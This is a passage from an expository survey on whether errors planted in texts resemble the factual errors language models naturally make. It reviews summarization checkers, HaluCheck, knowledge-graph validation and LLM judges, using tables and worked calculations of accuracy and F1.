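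A model can gain an advantage without seeing any test items. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* describes a model trained on data from the program that generated a video test. Its score rose by 18.8 points without the video, almost as much as with it (20.4 points). Udandarao and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 78.8% to 82.3%, when they trained a text-only model on more captions from the collection that supplied SugarCrepe's true captions. Both tests were visual, but corrupted facts carry a similar risk because the true sentence may come word for word from a Wikipedia article in the training data, while the corrupted version is new.

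Writing new sentences about old facts reduces this risk and still tests something the model could have learned. Facts newer than the training data are less suitable because the model could not have learned them. Schuster and colleagues' example is the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win Wimbledon, which was true until she won in 2019.

New facts are more useful as a control. With web search turned off, a model should do no better than chance on matched pairs about events after its training ended, unless it can guess the outcome or the sentences contain cues. Suppose it picks the true sentence in 60% of pairs about new facts and 90% of similarly built pairs about old ones. If cues and guesses help equally with both, the share of old facts it knows, *k*, satisfies

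$$0.9 = k + (1-k) \times 0.6$$

which gives *k* = 0.75. The model would know about 75% of the old facts and get the other 15 percentage points from cues and guesses.

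## Do planted errors resemble the errors models make?

Planted errors only partly resemble the errors models make. A planted error usually changes one thing in a text that is otherwise true, and the evaluator chooses what to change. Natural errors often come in groups, involve invented details, or follow from an earlier mistake. The table shows five kinds of error.

| Natural error | Example | Can changing one element produce it? |
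|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Marie Curie discovered the neutron | Yes, by replacing the subject, James Chadwick |
| Linked mistakes | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 for her research on radiation | No, the prize and the reason are both wrong for 1911 |
| Invented detail | A Lyon newspaper named Marie Curie its woman of the year in 1911 | No, there is no true fact to change |
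| Knock-on error | Marie Curie was born in 1857, so she was 54 when she won the 1911 prize | No, the wrong age follows from the wrong birth year |
| Omission | Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | No, the sentence is true but leaves out the two men who shared the prize |

Natural errors aren't always harder to catch than planted ones. Linked mistakes can make each other harder to notice, as in the second row, where the reason fits the physics prize. But a checker needs to spot only one of them to reject the text. A true-or-false question about the sentence can't detect omissions.

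### Early evidence from summaries

Researchers first compared planted and natural errors in news summaries, where each summary can be checked against its article. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced FactCC, a version of BERT trained to decide whether an article supports a sentence. They found that most errors in summaries written by models were wrong names, numbers or pronouns. To make training data, they used a program to alter sentences from news articles by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing "not".

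Some of the planted errors look unlike anything a summarizer would write. "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux", because the program could replace any name with any other name in the article. The errors made by models in the same paper are subtler. One article was about a mother who, according to police, left her disabled son in the woods, and a model's summary gave the son his mother's name and age. Another summary changed "the late 1970's" to 1970.

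FactCC still did fairly well, with a balanced accuracy of 74.2% on 503 sentences from real summaries. The same kind of model scored only 52.1% after training on FEVER's human-written claims, so errors planted for this task were much better training material than claims people wrote for a different task.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, measured how much less accurate checkers are on real errors than on planted ones. They trained some checkers on swaps like FactCC's and others on the tenth-best paraphrases from a paraphrasing model, expecting these paraphrases to contain more realistic mistakes. They tested both kinds of checker on real summaries from two collections. CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article's wording, while XSum summaries condense a BBC article into one sentence. The table gives balanced accuracy,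 for which guessing scores 50%.

| Training data | New planted errors of the same kind | Real errors, CNN/Daily Mail | Real errors, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | Over 90% | 72.3% to 76.7% | 50.9% to 53.6% |
| Poor paraphrases | Over 90% | 64.4% to 72.1% | 51.6% to 54.2% |
| 2,000 XSum summaries labeled by people | Not applicable | 55.9% at best | 65.6% to 78.7% |

This is partly because the models made different errors from the programs. On XSum, 60% of the errors by BART, a summarization model, added information that wasn't in the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, most errors came from merging sentences. One summary placed two boys in critical condition in the U.S. Virgin Islands, when they were in a hospital after returning from a trip there. Swapping one name for another rarely produces either kind of error. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes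 this as a general limit of rule-made errors, and *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) notes that FactCC fails on summaries that heavily reword the article.

The near-chance results on XSum probably have a second cause. XSum uses an article's opening sentence as its reference summary, and Goyal and Durrett cite a finding that 75% of these summaries contain errors or unsupported content. The training procedure labeled the unaltered summaries correct. Checkers trained this way would learn to accept added information, the most common error in XSum.

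Natural errors didn't transfer well either. Checkers trained on human-labeled XSum summaries scored at most 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, while those trained on crude swaps scored up to 76.7% there. Whether the training errors resemble those in the text being checked therefore matters more than whether they are natural.

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) classifies the errors models made in 2,250 summaries. Annotators found at least one error in 43% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones. Five of the seven error types match the five planted in FACTOR. The other two are information from outside the article and grammar so bad that the sentence is meaningless.

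Wrong references, such as "she" for a man, were one of the two most common types of error in CNN/Daily Mail summaries. They are rare in FACTOR's Wikipedia set, partly because of its contradiction filter. Summaries and encyclopedia text may naturally differ in how often these errors occur, but a filter can make the mix of planted errors less like the mix models produce.

The mix of errors that models make also changes as they improve. BART and another pretrained model made fewer errors than older systems on CNN/Daily Mail, mostly because they got more entities, relations and circumstances right. Wrong references and links therefore made up a larger share of their errors. Planted errors based on one generation of models may not resemble the errors the next generation makes.

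### Copying the errors of recent models

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, addressed this problem with a test called HaluCheck. They explain that natural errors are infrequent and unpredictable, vary from model to model, and are expensive to label. They therefore planted errors, after first analyzing what models get wrong.

Qiu and colleagues analyzed descriptions of people and other subjects that models had written. They split each description into single claims, labeled each claim true or false against Wikipedia, and counted how often each type of name or number appeared in a false claim. The rates were especially high for numbers and dates, and also notable for people and man-made objects. From these results, they derived three patterns: misattribution, wrong numbers and invented details.

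The count is only rough because it includes every name and number in a false claim, even the correct ones. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868", only the year is wrong, but Curie and Warsaw are counted too. Qiu and colleagues also didn't reproduce the natural frequency of errors. They altered 10%, 25% or 60% of the names and numbers they had identified in a Wikipedia passage, and balanced the evaluation set across obvious, moderate and subtle changes.

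HaluCheck has about 43,000 examples in English and Chinese. Three language models made the changes, and an example was kept only if all three rated it highly. People who checked samples judged about 98% of the changes to texts valid.

Most of the published examples contain several changed facts. In one, the Israeli duo Red Axes, formed in 2010 and based in Tel Aviv, becomes a Norwegian duo formed in 1985 and based in Reykjavik. The new nationality and city don't match, since Reykjavik is in Iceland. A model that wrongly described the band as Norwegian would more likely have put it in Oslo.

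HaluCheck also includes records of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools. Qiu and colleagues changed one step in each record and updated the later steps to follow from it, so the first error leads to others. In one record, a database returns the ID number 5 for an author and the agent reports it as 8. The tested model has to find the step where the first error occurred.

The table shows English results for five of the 14 models. A model could answer "uncertain", which earned half a point. The third column excludes those answers and gives the share of the remaining verdicts that were right.

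| Model | Score on texts | Right when it gave a verdict | Answered "uncertain" | Finding the false words (F1) | Score on agent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 91.8% | 16.6% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 74.2% | 8.5% | 0.47 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 75.3% | 15.8% | 0.43 | 72.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 84.4% | 55.6% | 0.43 | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 54.9% | 1.6% | 0.24 | 52.8% |

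GPT-5 Mini scored below GPT-5.4 because it abstained on more than half of the texts, but the verdicts it did give were correct more often. Even the better models were much worse at finding the false words than at detecting that a text contained an error.

Averaged over the models, detection was better for subtle changes (81.6%) than for moderate ones (76.7%). This may be because some of the "subtle" texts contain many errors. One published example, about a popular song, has five slightly wrong details and an invented claim about *Variety* magazine, so a checker needs to notice only one of six errors.

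A separate part of HaluCheck describes only things that don't exist, so a model could get full marks by calling every entry false. Qwen3-8B scored 95.9% on the English entries but only 53.8% on the mixed English texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.4% without accepting any entry as true. It answered "uncertain" for 93.2% of the entries and "false" for the rest.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the 14 models on natural errors. For texts, they used 400 examples from existing collections. Accuracy on these correlated strongly with accuracy on HaluCheck (0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese), so the models rank in much the same order on both tests. But a strong correlation is easier to get when accuracy varies this widely, from near guessing to about 85%, and it doesn't mean that a model catches the same share of natural errors as of planted ones.

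For agent records, the correlation was only 0.17 for accuracy but 0.69 for F1. Thirteen of the 14 models scored between 65.8% and 72.4% on HaluCheck's English agent records, so small differences could easily change their order. Qiu and colleagues call their benchmark a useful proxy for natural errors, and their evidence supports this much better for texts than for agents.

Two Qwen3 models improved on HaluCheck after training on its planted errors. On outside test sets, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. Goyal and Durrett's checkers had similarly done poorly on unfamiliar summaries.

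### One text, two sets of labels

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, compared GPT-4's error labels with human ones. GPT-4 wrote answers to questions in 30 languages and inserted errors of six kinds. In five of the languages, people then marked the errors without seeing where GPT-4 had put them. Both sets of labels describe the same planted errors, so comparing them doesn't show whether planted errors resemble natural ones.

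The choice of labels still made a large difference. In German, the main detector had an F1 of 0.895 against GPT-4's labels and 0.650 against the human ones. It also did worse against the human labels in the other four languages. The detector was trained on planted errors of the same kind, so it probably learned what GPT-4 counts as an error. People may miss some of those errors and mark others that GPT-4 made by accident. The human labels aren't fully reliable either, since on average the annotators agreed with GPT-4 more than with one another.

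Annotators for Obaid ul Islam and colleagues rated 40.5% of the errors as likely to fool a reader, 46.5% as unlikely to, and 13% as neutral. The paper reports that annotators found more than half of the errors convincing, but this includes those rated neutral.

The researchers then used the detector to estimate how often 11 models hallucinate in ordinary answers:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{P \times D}{R \times N}$$

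Here *D* is the number of tokens that the detector flags and *N* is the total number of tokens. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged tokens that are errors, and recall, *R*, is the share of errors that the detector flags. Estimates based on GPT-4's labels correlated at 0.83 with those based on human labels, and the researchers take this as support for using GPT-4's labels in the other 25 languages. But both sets of estimates use the same *D* and *N*, so they would tend to rise and fall together even if the labels disagreed considerably.

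Precision also depends on how common errors are. Annotators marked about four errors in each planted answer. If ordinary answers contain fewer, a larger share of the detector's flags will be false alarms, and the formula will overestimate the hallucination rate.

Planted errors can also make detection look almost solved. For *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues had a version of GPT-4.1 replace one sentence of a news summary with one containing a made-up detail. A simple classifier using the internal state of Gemma 2 9B detected these sentences with an F1 of 0.99. It scored 0.75 on stories with a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut. O'Neill and colleagues warn that planted sentences may contain patterns that natural errors lack, so the scores may be too high.

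### When false facts are rare

In tests with planted errors, often about half the statements are false, while real collections of facts may contain very few errors. That difference alone can make a checker look much worse on natural errors.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, February 2026) presents FactCheck, which tests five small models on three sets of facts. One set, FactBench, contains planted false facts. For the other two, people labeled facts sampled from the knowledge graphs DBpedia and YAGO as true or false. The errors in these samples are natural, but they come from building a database rather than from a language model's writing.

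The table shows how well the models identified false facts from internal knowledge alone. For comparison, the last two columns show calculated results for a checker that always rejects 80% of false facts and 30% of true ones, and for a coin toss.

| Set | Errors | Facts | Share false | Models' F1 on false facts | Fixed checker's F1 | Coin's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | Planted | 2,800 | 46% | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
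| DBpedia | Natural | 9,344 | 15% | 0.20 to 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| YAGO | Natural | 1,386 | 1% | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The fixed checker is equally good at telling true from false in all three sets, but its F1 falls from 0.74 to 0.05. If *p* is the share of facts that are false, *R* the share of false facts that the checker rejects, and *A* the share of true facts that it rejects, then:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pR}{pR + (1-p)A + p}$$

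As *p* shrinks, wrongly rejected true facts come to far outnumber correctly rejected false ones. Among 10,000 facts of which 1% are false, this checker would reject 80 false facts and 2,970 true ones, so 97% of its rejections would be wrong. This matters to anyone cleaning up a real database, but it doesn't show that its errors are hard to recognize.

To separate rarity from difficulty, we need the rates at which a model rejects false facts and true facts. Shami and colleagues don't list these rates, but we can estimate them from the F1 scores for true and false facts and the share of facts that are false, assuming every answer was a usable verdict. Rounding makes the results approximate. With the simplest prompt, Gemma 2 9B rejected 79% of false facts and 29% of true ones on FactBench, almost the same as the fixed checker. On DBpedia, it rejected 46% of false facts and 19% of true ones.

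If Gemma had kept its FactBench rates on DBpedia, its F1 would have fallen from 0.74 to 0.46. It actually fell to 0.36, so rarity accounts for about three-quarters of the drop, and the rest reflects Gemma being worse at telling true facts from false ones on DBpedia. By the same calculation, the five models' balanced accuracy was 67% to 75% on FactBench and 58% to 63% on DBpedia.

Natural errors may therefore be harder for these models, but the datasets differ in other ways. DBpedia's facts use 1,092 relations and FactBench's only ten, and FactBench leans toward famous entities. Evidence from the web raised Gemma's balanced accuracy from about 75% to 90% on FactBench, but only from 63% to 67% on DBpedia. Web pages probably cover famous people and simple relations better, which would help on FactBench whether or not its errors were planted.

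YAGO has only about 14 false facts, too few to settle the question, because a few wrong labels could change the result. Under the simplest prompt, GPT-4o mini got an F1 of 0.48 on YAGO's true facts, so it must have rejected about two-thirds of them. Its low score therefore can't be due to a strong bias toward calling facts true, which is how Shami and colleagues explain the low scores on YAGO.

### Testing the judges

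Planted errors have a clear advantage for testing automatic judges, because the tester knows exactly what is wrong with each answer. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues tested judges this way at EURECOM, a French research school, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can We Trust the Judges?", 2025). They took 100 questions with long answers from a collection of Google searches and made five versions of each answer. The first was a correct paraphrase, and each later version added more errors. A good judge should give each version a lower score than the one before.

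They measured this with two correlations between the version number and the judge's score. For both, −1 is perfect. Pearson's correlation measures how steadily the scores fall, and Kendall's measures whether they fall in the right order.

| Judge | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models scoring the whole answer | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS, with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
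| Language model plus a contradiction checker | −0.82 to −0.83 | −0.94 to −0.96 |

The program RAGAS splits the answer and the reference into single claims and compares them. The method in the last row does much the same with cheaper models. The Pearson correlation was −0.74 when Llama 3.3 70B judged whole answers and −0.83 when it only split them into claims, so a better language model doesn't fully explain the advantage of comparing claims.

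The test favors judges that count wrong details. One question asks which country the United States won its independence from. The second, third and fourth versions of the answer get dates and other details wrong but still name Britain. Only the fifth names Spain. A judge that scores mainly on whether the question is answered correctly could reasonably give the first four versions similar scores. Its correlation would be weaker, although it might be more useful to someone who only wants the answer. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes leave the core of an answer intact.

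They also had two people compare the program's altered answers with versions by a human expert, without knowing which was which. Of the 80 comparisons, 82.5% were ties. This suggests that a program can plant errors about as well as a person can, but the comparison included no natural errors.

Planted errors can also test human judges. Pagnoni and colleagues mixed some into the summaries their annotators were labeling, to check that the annotators were still paying attention.

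### Sensitivity and frequency

The main defense of planted errors is that they measure a model's sensitivity to a chosen error and aren't meant to estimate how often such errors occur. If a model can correctly state that Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize was for chemistry but accepts a sentence that says it was for physics, it has a weakness, even if no model would have written that sentence.

In false-premise questions, the false premise comes from the user, so planted errors should be compared with the mistakes people make rather than those models make. A swapped city may closely resemble a student's mistake even if it is unlike a model's hallucination.

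This defense doesn't extend to claims about how often a model hallucinates, or to claims that a detector will work on ordinary text. Supporting those claims requires natural errors, or a check like the one Muhlgay and colleagues made when they compared FACTOR results with text that two models wrote.

Evaluators can better estimate how a detector will perform on natural errors if they report results for each kind of error. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong names and 40% of invented details. It would catch 80% of the errors in a planted set made up of 80% wrong names and 20% invented details, but only 60% of a model's natural errors if those were 40% wrong names and 60% invented details. An evaluator can correct for this difference by labeling a modest sample of natural errors to estimate how common each kind is, provided that planted errors of each kind are as hard to spot as natural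 ones.
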